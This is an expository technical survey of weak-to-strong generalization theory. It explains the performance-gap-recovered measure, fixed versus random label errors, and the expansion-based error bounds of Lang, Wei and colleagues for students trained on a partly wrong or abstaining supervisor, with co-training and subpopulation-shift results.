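# Expansion and misfit theories of weak-to-strong generalization when the supervisor is right only on some inputs

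## Supervisors that are right on some inputs and wrong on others

Weak-to-strong generalization happens when a capable model trains on labels from a less capable source and becomes more accurate than that source. The source is called the supervisor, and it may be a small model, a hand-written rule or a person. The model that trains on its labels is called the student. In most studies the student has already gone through pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns general patterns from a large body of text or images.

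Supervisors seldom make mistakes evenly across inputs. A general practitioner may be right about nearly every chest infection and wrong about most rare skin diseases, a difference that the doctor's average error rate doesn't show. A student trained on this doctor's judgements gets excellent labels for chest infections and bad ones for rare skin diseases, with no indication of which labels are reliable.

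### The basic experiment and its measure

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, introduced the name. People may in future have to supervise AI systems that are smarter than they are, and the team studied this problem with existing models by using a small model in place of the human supervisor. First they fine-tuned the small model (trained it further on one task) with correct labels and collected its predictions on new examples. Then they fine-tuned a much larger model on those predictions. Finally, they fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels instead, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision, and called this result the strong ceiling.

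Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of test examples, the ceiling model on 90% and the student on 80%. The student has closed half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model, so its PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that training on the wrong labels did not lower its accuracy.

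On 22 language benchmarks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On the data behind ChatGPT's reward model, which predicts which answer people will prefer, the usual figure was about 10%. Newer methods can do far better on some tasks. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two of them spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a chat-preference task and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of AI agents then reached 0.97 in five days. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on code, and a trial on a production model brought no significant gain.

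It is surprising that a student can outperform its supervisor, since training pushes it to match the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones. Burns and colleagues suggested that a pretrained student may already represent the task well, so the labels only have to elicit that representation. This may be right, but it doesn't explain which of the supervisor's errors the student avoids and which it reproduces. Explaining that requires a way to describe where the supervisor is right.

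### Pseudolabels and coverage

The terms used here come from *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024). Every input x has a true label y(x). The supervisor either gives x a pseudolabel ỹ(x) or abstains. The inputs with a pseudolabel form the covered set S, and the rest form the uncovered set T. The covered set is divided into S<sup>good</sup>, where the pseudolabel is correct, and S<sup>bad</sup>, where it is wrong. The supervisor's error rate α is the share of S that lies in S<sup>bad</sup>.

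Lang and colleagues define these sets separately for each true class in their proofs, because a supervisor may do well on one class and badly on another. They also allow finer divisions, as long as all inputs in a part have the same true label, and they assume that α is strictly between 0 and 1/2 in every part. Other work, including *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024), uses the same sets.

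A student can improve on its supervisor in two ways. In pseudolabel correction, it is more accurate than the pseudolabels on covered inputs. In coverage expansion, it is accurate on uncovered inputs, for which it never saw any label. Both are difficult because training minimizes the student's disagreement with ỹ on S, while the goal is to minimize its disagreement with y on all inputs.

### Fixed errors and random noise

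Statisticians have studied wrong labels for decades, mostly by treating them as noise. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) surveys the main models. In the simplest, random classification noise, each label is flipped with a probability η that is the same for every input and below one half.

This kind of noise turns out to be fairly harmless. Take a classifier with true error R. It disagrees with a noisy label in two cases. Either the label is honest and the classifier errs, which has probability (1 − η)R, or the label has flipped and the classifier is right, which has probability η(1 − R). The two add up to

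η + (1 − 2η)R.

With η = 0.2, a perfect classifier disagrees with 20% of the labels, and a classifier that errs on 10% of inputs disagrees with 26%. Lower true error always means lower disagreement. So with enough data, a student that looks for the best fit to the noisy labels will also find the best fit to the true labels.

A supervisor that is itself a model or a rule gives the same label whenever it sees the same input, so its errors are a fixed function of the input rather than random. If it is wrong on 20% of covered inputs, a perfect classifier disagrees with 20% of its labels, while a copy of the supervisor disagrees with none. Training therefore penalizes the student for every mistake it corrects. More data does not help. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, naive fitting should yield a perfect imitation of the supervisor and a PGR of zero.

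More refined models of label noise do not fit a fixed supervisor either. Under class-conditional noise, the flip rate depends only on the true class, but a fixed supervisor can be always right on one input and always wrong on another of the same class. Massart noise lets the rate vary from input to input but keeps it below one half everywhere, whereas a fixed supervisor has a rate of exactly 1 wherever it errs. Tsybakov noise lets the rate come arbitrarily close to one half, provided that the share of inputs with a rate above ½ − t shrinks towards zero as t does. A supervisor that is wrong on a fifth of inputs breaks this condition, because that share never falls below a fifth.

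The widest category is instance-dependent noise, which *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) defines as any process in which the chance of a wrong label depends on both the input and its true label. Burns and colleagues use this term for their supervisors' errors. Lang and colleagues doubt that it fits, since a fixed supervisor's chance of mislabeling a given input is always 0 or 1. The dispute seems to be mostly about terminology. One can call a fixed supervisor an extreme case of instance-dependent noise, but the theorems that assume noise rates below one half do not apply to it.

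The same difference appears in experiments. Burns and colleagues took a language model's internal representation of a set of science questions, a long list of numbers for each question, and built weak supervisors that used only the first part of the list. A student with access to the whole list could reproduce any of these supervisors exactly, and the students hardly improved on them. The team then made a second set of labels by flipping true labels at random until their accuracy matched that of the weak supervisors. Students trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels. In a third version, the team added random flips to one weak supervisor's output, and the student reached about the accuracy the supervisor had before the flips. Training had averaged out the random flips but apparently not the supervisor's fixed errors.

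Treating a human supervisor as a fixed function is an idealization, because a person may label the same item differently on two days. It still seems closer to the truth than treating human errors as coin tosses. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) reports that human labelling errors correlate with the input text, so models can learn them, and that models' robustness to random noise does not carry over to these errors. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) also treats annotation errors as structured and predictable. Burns and colleagues worry that future models may be very good at predicting what people will say, and could therefore copy human mistakes more easily than the students in their experiments copied the mistakes of small models.

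### The two-word rule

Lang and colleagues illustrate the setting with a supervisor so crude that anyone can see how it goes wrong. The task is to decide whether a film review is positive or negative. If the review contains the word "incredible", the rule labels it positive. If it contains "horrible", the rule labels it negative. Otherwise the rule abstains. (Assume that no review contains both words.)

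One of their examples is a review that calls watching a film "an incredible burden". The true label is negative, but the rule labels it positive, so the review lies in S<sup>bad</sup>. Deleting "incredible" makes the review uncovered, and replacing it with "horrible" moves the review to S<sup>good</sup>, though neither edit changes the meaning much.

A bag-of-words classifier trained on the rule's labels can learn the rule and nothing about sentiment. Such a classifier ignores word order. It gives each word a weight and predicts from the sign of the total weight of the words in a review. It can put a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on everything else. This matches the rule on every covered review, so no other choice of weights fits the labels better. On uncovered reviews the total is always zero, so the classifier can only guess. A penalty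 on large weights could push some of the weight onto other words, but the basic training objective does not discourage copying the rule.

The second student is a linear classifier on sentence embeddings from SentenceBERT, a pretrained language model. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a passage, and passages with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. The classifier has no separate weight for the word "incredible". The three versions of the burden review should have similar embeddings, so a classifier that labels the first one positive will tend to label the other two positive as well. But the version with "horrible" has a negative pseudolabel. To reproduce the rule's mistake on one review, the student has to depart from the rule's label on another, so the classifier that best fits the pseudolabels may not make the mistake. In Lang and colleagues' experiments, the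 bag-of-words student reproduced the rule exactly, while the SentenceBERT student corrected it on one of the two classes.

Burns and colleagues saw something similar with language models. When they wrote the supervisor's label into every prompt, copying it became trivial, and the average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

A theory based only on the supervisor therefore cannot explain the effect, because both students have the same supervisor. Lang and colleagues applied an earlier error bound, from Fu and colleagues (2020), to the two-word rule. The bound on the student's error is 4α(1 − α) on covered inputs, and every uncovered input counts as a mistake. For a supervisor that is wrong 20% of the time (α = 0.2), the bound on covered inputs is 64%, more than three times the supervisor's error rate. The bound is valid, but it cannot show that the student does better than its supervisor.

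### Two supervisors with the same average

An average error rate doesn't capture the student's representation or where the errors occur. The local error rate of one part of the input space is the share of pseudolabels in that part that are wrong. For example, two supervisors might each label every input in a space made up of ten equally common topics.

| | Local error rate in topics 1–8 | Local error rate in topics 9 and 10 | Average error rate |
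|---|---|---|---|
| Even supervisor | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Uneven supervisor | 0% | 100% | 20% |

In each topic, the even supervisor always mislabels a particular fifth of the inputs and labels the rest correctly. The uneven supervisor labels every input correctly in eight topics and every input incorrectly in the other two.

The uneven supervisor is an extreme case. With only two possible labels, a supervisor that guessed would be right about half the time, so an error rate of 100% requires a firm misconception. Milder versions are plausible. Diochnos notes that a model that produces pseudolabels may be systematically biased in some parts of the domain and wrong there more than half the time. A more cautious supervisor might recognize its limits and abstain on topics 9 and 10. Those topics would then be uncovered, and the student would have no labels there instead of false ones.

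The even and uneven supervisors are both 80% accurate, so by the usual measure they are equally good and leave the same gap for a given student to close. Do they also produce equally good students? Can the uneven supervisor's student get anything right in the two topics where every label it saw was wrong?

Supervisors with the same average error can produce students with different errors. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an example for numerical predictions in which the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The difference depends only on whether the student can represent the largest component of the supervisors' error.

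Two families of theory are meant to explain when a student will not repeat its supervisor's mistakes. Expansion theories, including that of Lang and colleagues, depend on whether wrongly labelled and unlabelled inputs have enough correctly labelled neighbours (inputs that count as close to them, such as paraphrases), and whether the student gives neighbours the same label. Misfit theories, which Li and Cai trace to Charikar and colleagues (2024), depend on the set of functions that the student can express. If a supervisor's error lies outside that set, the student cannot reproduce it, so some disagreement with the supervisor, called the misfit, remains after training.

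## Proofs that correct labels can repair wrong ones nearby

Suppose four film reviews make the same criticism in different words. The supervisor correctly labels three of them negative but labels the fourth positive. A student that gives all four the same label disagrees with the supervisor on one review if it chooses negative and on three if it chooses positive. Training rewards agreement with the supervisor, so the student learns to label all four negative, including the one the supervisor got wrong.

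This correction requires the student to treat the four reviews alike, because otherwise it could match all four pseudolabels, including the wrong one. It also requires the correct labels to outnumber the wrong ones. If the supervisor had labelled three of the reviews positive, the same training would have made the student wrong about all four. Expansion theories extend this reasoning from one small group of reviews to a whole population of inputs whose neighbourhoods overlap.

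### Neighbourhoods, robustness and expansion

A neighbourhood function assigns to every input x a set N(x) of inputs that count as close to it. Lang and colleagues allow any such function that is symmetric, meaning that if x′ is a neighbour of x, then x is a neighbour of x′. For text, N(x) might contain all fluent paraphrases of x. For inputs with embeddings, it might contain every input whose embedding is within some distance r of x's embedding. The neighbourhood of a set U, written N(U), contains all the neighbours of its members.

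Robustness describes how consistently a student f labels an input and its neighbours. Let r(f, x) be the probability that f gives a random neighbour of x a different label from x itself:

r(f, x) = P(f(x′) ≠ f(x) | x′ ∈ N(x)).

The student is η-robust at x if r(f, x) is at most η. If η = 0, the student gives every neighbour of x the same label as x. Researchers call this adversarial robustness, because an adversary who chose the neighbour still couldn't change the label. A robust student isn't necessarily accurate, since a classifier that calls every review positive is perfectly robust but mislabels every negative review.

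Expansion concerns the inputs rather than the student. Take two sets of inputs, A and B, and write P(U | B) for the share of B that lies in U. Lang and colleagues say that (c, q)-expansion holds on (A, B) if

P(N(U) | A) > c · P(U | B)

for every subset U of B that makes up more than a share q of B. For example, let B be the correctly labelled reviews and A the wrongly labelled ones, and let c be 0.8. Then any half of the correctly labelled reviews must have neighbours among more than 40% of the wrongly labelled ones. The number q exempts small sets, which may have few neighbours.

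These definitions turn the example of the four reviews into a general argument. Let x′ be a correctly labelled input that the student gets right, and let x be a neighbour of x′ that has the same true label but a wrong pseudolabel. If the student is robust at x′ (with η = 0), then

f(x) = f(x′) = y(x′) = y(x).

A student that is right at x′ and robust there also gets x right, and so disagrees with the supervisor at x. If the student instead copies the supervisor's error at x, robustness at x′ makes it wrong there too, where the pseudolabel was correct, so it gains one agreement with the supervisor but loses another. Expansion determines how many wrongly labelled inputs have correctly labelled neighbours, and so how many errors the student can copy before its total disagreement with the supervisor becomes too high.

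### The theorem of Wei and colleagues

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, proved a bound of this kind before anyone used the term weak-to-strong generalization. They studied self-training, in which a model trains on the predictions of an earlier model. The earlier model acts as the supervisor and labels every input, though it doesn't have to be weaker than the model it trains.

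In these proofs, two inputs are neighbours if their sets of permitted transformations overlap. An input's set contains everything within a small distance of the input or of an altered copy of it, such as a cropped version of a photograph. Each input is therefore its own neighbour, and every set of inputs is contained in its own neighbourhood.

The theorem, numbered 4.3 in the paper, has three assumptions:

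- The supervisor mislabels less than one third of every class. Call the largest of these shares ā.
- Within each class, every set that makes up at most a share ā of the class has a neighbourhood more than three times its own size. The factor c in the bound is the smaller of this expansion factor and 1/ā, since a neighbourhood can't be larger than the class.
- The classes are separated. Only a share μ of inputs, ideally close to zero, has a permitted transformation with a different true label.

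The student minimizes a weighted sum of two quantities, its disagreement with the pseudolabels and its inconsistency, which is the share of inputs at which some transformation changes its answer. The weights are (c + 1)/(c − 1) and 2c/(c − 1). Under these assumptions, the trained student satisfies

student error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × supervisor error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ.

Wei and colleagues sketch the proof for a simple case, in which the student is perfectly consistent and disagrees with the pseudolabels exactly as often as they are wrong. This level of disagreement is a natural assumption because the true labelling has it too. For example, suppose a class has 1,000 inputs, 200 of them mislabelled, with c = 5, and the student repeats 60 of the supervisor's errors.

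1. The neighbourhood of these 60 inputs contains at least 300 inputs, including the 60 themselves.
2. At most 200 of the 300 have wrong pseudolabels, so at least 100 have correct ones.
3. The student gives each of those 100 the same label as a neighbour it gets wrong. It is therefore wrong on all 100, and disagrees with 100 correct pseudolabels.
4. On the other 140 mislabelled inputs the student is right, so it disagrees with the supervisor there too.
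5. This makes at least 240 disagreements, but the student has only 200.

So the student can't repeat 60 errors. It can repeat 50, because the same count then gives 50 + 150 = 200. Correcting the other 150 errors uses up 150 of its disagreements, which leaves at most 50 for inputs where the supervisor was right. The student makes at most 50 old errors and 50 new ones, or 10% in all. In general, each kind of error occurs on at most a share α/(c − 1) of the inputs, where α is the supervisor's error rate, so the theorem's bound is 2α/(c − 1).

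The full proof covers students that are inconsistent on some inputs. Wei and colleagues show that any classifier's error is at most its weighted sum minus the supervisor's error rate. For the true labelling, this bound is no larger than the right-hand side of the theorem. The student minimizes the weighted sum, so its bound is no larger than the true labelling's, and its error is therefore at most the right-hand side of the theorem.

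### How strong the guarantee is

With 20% wrong labels, c = 5 and perfect separation, the theorem guarantees that the student makes at most half as many errors as its supervisor. But c can't exceed 1/ā, so if the supervisor mislabels 20% of every class, c is at most 5 and the theorem can't give a bound on the student's error rate below 10%. That bound requires every set of 200 inputs in the class of 1,000 to have the whole class as its neighbourhood. The same calculation for higher error rates shows how quickly the guarantee weakens.

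| Share of wrong labels in every class | Largest possible c | Best bound on the student's error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 2.2% |
| 20% | 5 | 10% |
| 30% | 3.3 | 25.7% |
| 33.3% | 3 | 33.3% |

The last row shows why the assumptions set limits of one third and 3, since the bound there equals the supervisor's own error rate.

Imperfect separation also weakens the bound. With c = 5, each percentage point of μ adds 2.5 points to the bound, so at μ = 4% the bound in the example is back at 20% and no longer guarantees an improvement. This limits how large neighbourhoods can be, because larger ones give more expansion but eventually include inputs from other classes.

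Wei and colleagues calculate the expansion for clusters of points that follow a normal distribution in many dimensions. With a small radius, every set of up to half a cluster has a neighbourhood at least 1.5 times its size, but the theorem requires more expansion than that. Tripling the radius gives a factor of 6 for sets of up to 16% of a cluster. A supervisor that mislabels 16% of each cluster then meets the theorem's conditions, and if the clusters are well separated, the student's error is at most 6.4%.

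Expansion has to hold in the population of inputs, but it need not hold in the training set. Two training examples are rarely neighbours, since most inputs between them are missing from the sample. A method that passed labels from one training example to the next would therefore soon run out of neighbours to label. But a neural network may give neighbouring inputs the same label even if it never saw them in training, and Wei and colleagues use standard results on generalization to extend their bound to finite training sets.

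### Only the mislabelled inputs need to expand

The assumption about expansion is stronger than the counting argument needs. It covers every small set in a class, while the argument applies it only to errors that the student repeats, which are all mislabelled inputs. In their appendix, Wei and colleagues prove a version that uses only these. It requires every set V of mislabelled inputs with probability above q to have enough correctly labelled neighbours of the same class:

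P(correctly labelled neighbours of V) > P(V) + δ,

where δ is a safety margin. The limits of one third and 3 are gone. Instead, the correctly labelled neighbours have to outnumber the mislabelled inputs, as they did among the four reviews.

The bound applies if the share of inputs on which the student disagrees with the supervisor or is inconsistent is at most the supervisor's error rate plus δ. It is

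student error ≤ 2(q + inconsistency) + disagreement − supervisor error.

For a perfectly consistent student that disagrees with the pseudolabels exactly as often as they are wrong, this bound is 2q. If q is 1%, the student's error is at most 2%, whether the supervisor was wrong on 10% of inputs or on 30%. The bound depends on how the errors are arranged, because q can be small when the errors are scattered and have correctly labelled neighbours, but it must be at least as large as any cluster of errors that has none.

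### The theorem of Lang and colleagues

Theorem 4.3 fits weak-to-strong training badly in two ways. The student's training objective contains the expansion factor c, which one would have to know in advance. The theorem also doesn't allow the supervisor to abstain. One can count abstentions as errors, but Lang and colleagues show that the supervisor must then cover at least two thirds of all inputs. Their own Theorem 4.1 applies to any student that meets its conditions, however it was trained. It deals only with covered inputs, and they treat uncovered inputs in a separate theorem.

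Theorem 4.1 bounds the error separately in each part of the input space. For the covered inputs in one part, let α be the local error rate, d the share of pseudolabels with which the student disagrees, and ρ the share of inputs at which the student is not robust (with η = 0). Then

student error ≤ d + α(1 − 3c/2) + 2α/(1 − 2α) × ρ.

Without assuming expansion, the best general bound on the student's error is d + α, because every error is either a disagreement with the supervisor or a copied mistake. Expansion lowers this bound by 3cα/2, and imperfect robustness raises it.

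Here expansion runs from correctly labelled inputs to wrongly labelled ones. The sets that must expand are those on which some available student is both right and robust. These sets depend on the type of student, which is how the student's representation enters the theory. Both sides of the condition are proportions, so c is normally at most 1 and is not comparable with Wei and colleagues' c, which must exceed 3.

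The theorem requires the exempted share q to be below ¾(1 − 2α) and the share of inputs on which the student disagrees or is not robust to be at most (1 − α + 3cα)/4. Lang and colleagues state the same conditions in the version published at NeurIPS 2024. The constant 3/2 follows from the proof in the preprint, which contains the term 2cΔ with a free parameter Δ. Setting Δ to ¾ gives the published theorem.

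The proof starts from the inputs the student gets right. Take again 1,000 covered inputs with the same true label, 200 of them mislabelled, and a perfectly robust student that disagrees with 200 pseudolabels. Let c be 0.8. Suppose the student is wrong on 100 of the 800 correctly labelled inputs. It is right on the other 700, or 87.5%, so by expansion at least 70% of the mislabelled inputs (0.8 × 87.5%) have a neighbour among those 700. Because the student is robust, it corrects at least these 140. That makes at least 240 disagreements, but the student has only 200. If it makes 50 new errors instead, it is right on 750 inputs and corrects at least 150 wrong labels, which gives at least 200 disagreements. So 50 is the most new errors it can make. In that case it also repeats 50 of the 200 wrong labels, so its error rate is at most 10%.

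For these numbers, the formula in Theorem 4.1, which Lang and colleagues simplified for readability, gives 16%. The sharper version in their appendix gives exactly 10%.

A low d improves the bound, but a perfect copy of the supervisor, which has d = 0 and corrects nothing, fails the theorem's conditions when there is enough expansion. The copy can't be robust where correctly and wrongly labelled inputs are neighbours, because it gives them different labels, and with enough expansion most correctly labelled inputs have such neighbours. For example, changing a single word can reverse the answer of the bag-of-words classifier that learned the two-word rule.

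### Why the local error rate must be below one half

The formula breaks down when α reaches one half because the denominator 1 − 2α becomes zero. More fundamentally, consistency spreads whichever label is more common, even if it is wrong. Suppose a task has only two labels, 60% of the pseudolabels in one part are wrong, and the student gives every input in that part the same label. The student disagrees with the supervisor on 60% of the inputs if it chooses the correct label, but on only 40% if it chooses the wrong one, so the student that fits best is wrong on every input in the part.

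The parts can be chosen largely freely, so one can adapt them to the supervisor. Dividing the inputs more finely, for example by topic, can give tighter bounds because each part then has its own α and c. The bounds can still cover a region where most labels are wrong if it is merged with better regions of the same class until the average share of wrong labels falls below one half.

Such merging requires expansion to hold across the merged part, so enough of the mislabelled inputs in the bad region need neighbours in the better regions. The resulting bound applies only to the average error over the whole part, so it doesn't show how the student does in the bad region.

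### How much expansion is enough

Theorem 4.1 applies whenever c is above zero, but a bound that exceeds the supervisor's own error rate is no evidence of improvement. A simple case shows how large c has to be. Let the student be perfectly robust, so that ρ = 0, and let it disagree with the pseudolabels exactly as often as they are wrong, so that d = α. The bound becomes

α + α(1 − 3c/2) = α(2 − 3c/2),

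which is below α only if c is greater than 2/3. Lang and colleagues don't state this threshold, but it follows directly from their formula.

In the example with 200 mislabelled inputs, suppose that some available student is right and robust on all 800 others. If c is above 2/3, then more than two thirds of the mislabelled inputs (at least 134) have at least one correctly labelled neighbour, and up to 66 may have none.

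The condition must also hold for less accurate students. If a student is right and robust on only 90% of the 800, more than 60% of the mislabelled inputs must have a neighbour within that 90%. So having a few correctly labelled inputs that neighbour nearly all the mislabelled ones isn't enough if a student might get those few wrong.

The sharper version of the theorem lowers the threshold when α is below one third. Solving it for the same student gives

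c > (1 − α)/(2 − 3α).

With 20% wrong labels, the threshold is about 0.57, or at least 115 of the 200 mislabelled inputs. It approaches one half as α approaches zero. The comparison of the two versions below also assumes a supervisor that is wrong 20% of the time.

| c | Bound from Theorem 4.1 | Bound from the sharper version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 22.9% |
| 2/3 | 20% | 16% |
| 0.8 | 16% | 10% |
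| 1 | 10% | 0% |

The theorem guarantees an improvement only when these thresholds are met. A student may well beat its supervisor with less expansion, since the proof assumes the worst arrangement of errors that the conditions allow.

Lang and colleagues also translated Wei and colleagues' relaxed theorem into their own notation. In that version expansion runs the other way, from mislabelled inputs to correctly labelled ones, and c has to exceed α/(1 − α), or 0.25 for a supervisor that is wrong 20% of the time. This means that the correctly labelled neighbours must outnumber the mislabelled inputs. The 0.25 threshold isn't directly comparable with 2/3 because the two factors measure different things.

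When both theorems apply, the relaxed theorem can give the stronger guarantee. With q = 0, a perfectly robust student and d = α, it guarantees no errors. But it then covers only students that disagree or are non-robust on at most a share α of the inputs. If no student can fit the pseudolabels better than the true labelling does, this excludes every student that falls short of the best possible fit, which training on a finite sample can't guarantee. The sharper version of Theorem 4.1 still applies when the student disagrees or is non-robust on as much as 1 − q − α of the inputs. Its bound is also less sensitive to imperfect robustness when α is below one third. At 20% wrong labels, each percentage point of non-robust inputs adds 2 points to the relaxed bound and about 0.67 to the bound in Theorem 4.1.

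### Students that are only mostly consistent

No real student gives every input the same label as all of its neighbours. If N(x) contains every fluent paraphrase of a review, the student is non-robust at x if even one strange paraphrase changes its answer. This may be true of nearly all inputs, which would put ρ close to 1. With 20% wrong labels, the last term of Theorem 4.1 alone would be almost 67%, and the theorem's conditions would also fail. Training can make a student more resistant to such changes, but Lang and colleagues point out that students improve on their supervisors without it, so perfect robustness can't be necessary.

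The proofs require the student to be consistent only on average. Let γ be the probability that the student gives different labels to a random input and a random neighbour of it. By Markov's inequality, the student fails to be η-robust on at most a fraction γ/η of inputs. For example, if γ is 1%, at most 10% of inputs get a different label from more than a tenth of their neighbours. Every input may still have some neighbour that the student labels differently.

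The definition of expansion then has to change too, because having a correctly labelled neighbour no longer guarantees that the student will correct a wrong label. Suppose a correctly labelled review has 100 equally common paraphrases, 95 labelled correctly and 5 wrongly. A student whose answer may differ on 5% of these neighbours can copy the supervisor's wrong labels on all 5.

Robust expansion rules this out. Lang and colleagues treat the inputs as points in a network and connect each pair of neighbours x and x′ by a link with weight P(x)P(x′), so that links between common inputs count for more. For a set U, they consider all sets V that still account for at least a share 1 − η of the total weight of U's links. The robust neighbourhood size of U in A is the smallest share of A that such a V can contain:

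P<sub>1−η</sub>(U, A) = min P(V | A), over all V with w(V, U) ≥ (1 − η) · w(N(U), U),

where w(V, U) is the total weight of the links between V and U. Robust expansion requires this quantity, instead of the ordinary neighbourhood size, to exceed c · P(U | B). In the example of the 100 paraphrases, with η = 0.05, the 95 correctly labelled ones already carry 95% of the weight. V can leave out all 5 wrong ones, so the robust neighbourhood among the wrongly labelled inputs is empty.

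The rest of the proof barely changes. If the student is η-robust everywhere in U, the neighbours it gives the same label carry at least 1 − η of the weight. These neighbours therefore form one of the sets V in the definition, so robust expansion guarantees that they include enough wrongly labelled inputs. Theorem 4.1 still holds, but ρ is now the share of inputs at which the student is not η-robust. Setting η = 0 gives the original definitions.

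This answers the objection in principle, but the remaining requirement is strict. Consider an ideal case in which all inputs of a class are equally common neighbours of one another and 20% of the labels are wrong. With η = 0.05, V can leave out 5% of the class. Even if everything it leaves out is mislabelled, it still contains three quarters of the mislabelled inputs, so the robust expansion factor is about 0.75, while the ordinary one is 1. With this robust factor, and again with d = α, the sharper bound guarantees an improvement if the student fails to be 0.05-robust on fewer than one input in six. Markov's inequality ensures this only if fewer than about 0.8% of neighbouring pairs get different labels.

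Rare errors are even harder to repair. If only 2% of the labels in this class were wrong, the mislabelled inputs would carry 2% of the weight, so η would have to be below 0.02 for any robust expansion to remain. A student that is consistent with 98% of each input's neighbours could copy all of the supervisor's mistakes.

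## Proofs that a student can be right where it had no labels

A supervisor that abstains on part of the input space gives the student no labels to fit there, so two students can fit the pseudolabels equally well and still disagree on every uncovered input. A proof that a student gets uncovered inputs right therefore has to assume some connection between them and the covered ones. The earliest proofs of this kind concern co-training, a method from the 1990s for learning from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones.

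### Two views of the same page

Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, classify university web pages using two "views" of each page, the words on it and the words in links that point to it. They assume that either view would be enough to classify the page, given enough labelled data.

Suppose a rule labels a page as a professor's home page if a link to it contains the words "my advisor", and otherwise abstains. A student model trains on the rule's labels but sees only the text of each page. It may learn that professors' pages often mention research interests, and can then recognize professors' pages that the rule left unlabeled. In co-training, the text classifier also labels new pages, and the link classifier in turn learns new phrases from them.

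This can go wrong if the pages that the rule covers are unusual. If "my advisor" links pointed only to chemists' pages, the student might learn to recognize chemists instead of professors. Blum and Mitchell exclude this by assuming conditional independence, which means that among pages of the same true class, the words in the links carry no information about the words on the page. The text of the professors' pages that the rule covers is then a random sample of the text of all professors' pages.

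Independence also takes care of the rule's mistakes. They are a fixed function of the links, but a student that sees only text has no way to predict which pages of a class they fall on. For this student they are random noise, so the rate at which it disagrees with the labels reveals its true error. In Lang and colleagues' restatement, if the supervisor mislabels a share α of a class and the student disagrees with a share d of the pseudolabels there, then

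student error ≤ (d − α)/(1 − 2α),

and the same bound applies to covered and uncovered inputs. With 20% wrong labels and 26% disagreement, the student's error is at most 10% on both.

Treating silence as a negative label makes the problem harder. Suppose the rule labels a third of professors' pages positive and every other page negative. The correct classifier disagrees with the rule on two thirds of professors' pages, while a classifier that calls every page negative disagrees on only one third, so ordinary training leads to the useless classifier. In an extended version of their paper, Blum and Mitchell avoid this by measuring disagreement separately on pages labeled positive and pages labeled negative, then adding the two rates. Their proof then works whenever the share of positive pages with wrong labels and the share of negative pages with wrong labels add up to less than 1.

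Blum and Mitchell tested co-training on the task of picking out course home pages from 1,051 pages at four computer science departments. Starting from 12 labelled pages, co-training lowered the combined classifier's error from 11.1% to 5.0%. The text classifier's error fell from 12.9% to 6.2%, but the link classifier's fell only from 12.4% to 11.6%. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that independence holds. Blum and Mitchell doubt that it does, because independence would allow a program to learn the task from unlabelled pages and one slightly useful rule.

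### Expansion instead of independence

Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001), in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, proved an error bound for rules that label only some inputs, but they kept the assumption of independence. Balcan, Blum and Yang (2004), in *Co-Training and Expansion*, replaced it with a much weaker one. In their analysis, each view has a classifier that is either confident that an input is positive or has no opinion. Let C₁ and C₂ be the sets of inputs on which the two classifiers are confident. Expansion requires that, among positive inputs,

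P(exactly one is confident) ≥ ε × min(P(both are confident), P(neither is confident))

for every possible pair of confident sets and some fixed ε above zero. Inputs on which exactly one classifier is confident are the useful ones, because there one view can teach the other something new.

For example, suppose pages are clustered by their links and separately by their text, and all pages in a cluster have the same class. Under independence, each link cluster would share pages with every text cluster of its class. Balcan and colleagues let each link cluster share pages with only three text clusters. One labelled page then determines the class of its whole link cluster, and therefore of those three text clusters, and therefore of every link cluster that shares pages with them. If the clusters form a well-connected network, the labels reach the whole class after enough rounds. The theorem requires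 a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε, whereas one round is enough under independence.

Some expansion is close to necessary, because without it the classifiers may reach a point where neither can help the other. But the proof also requires that a confident classifier is never wrong, so it doesn't cover a supervisor that makes mistakes.

For that case, Balcan and colleagues offer only a rough calculation and a simulation, in which a link between clusters has a 10%, 1% or 0.1% chance of leading to the wrong class. Correct labels spread exponentially through the positive class, but wrong ones also spread exponentially through the negative class, somewhat later. If the classes are equally common, overall accuracy rises until the share of positives reached and the share of negatives wrongly reached add up to 1, then falls. Spreading labels for many rounds can therefore undo the earlier gains,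 even if few links are bad.

### From one subpopulation to another

Learning on covered inputs and predicting on uncovered ones is a case of domain adaptation, in which a model has labels in a source domain but must perform well in a target domain. A standard method gives more weight to source examples that are common in the target domain, which requires every kind of target input to also occur in the source domain. If the supervisor always abstains on the same inputs, the covered and uncovered inputs don't overlap, so no weighting can make the covered inputs represent the uncovered ones.

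Cai, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift*, use expansion to bridge the gap between a source domain and a target domain. They divide the domains into pairs of subpopulations, S<sub>i</sub> in the source and T<sub>i</sub> in the target, that share a true label. For example, S<sub>i</sub> might contain photographs of poodles eating dog food and T<sub>i</sub> photographs of Labradors eating meat, both in the class "dog". The supervisor may be wrong everywhere in the target domain, but in every S<sub>i</sub> it must give the correct label more often than any other label, by a margin of at least γ.

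Their definition of expansion gives S<sub>i</sub> and T<sub>i</sub> equal weight. For some c > 1, every set that makes up at most half of the pair must have a neighbourhood that is at least c times its size or fills the whole pair. Since S<sub>i</sub> is half of the pair, its neighbourhood must include part of T<sub>i</sub>.

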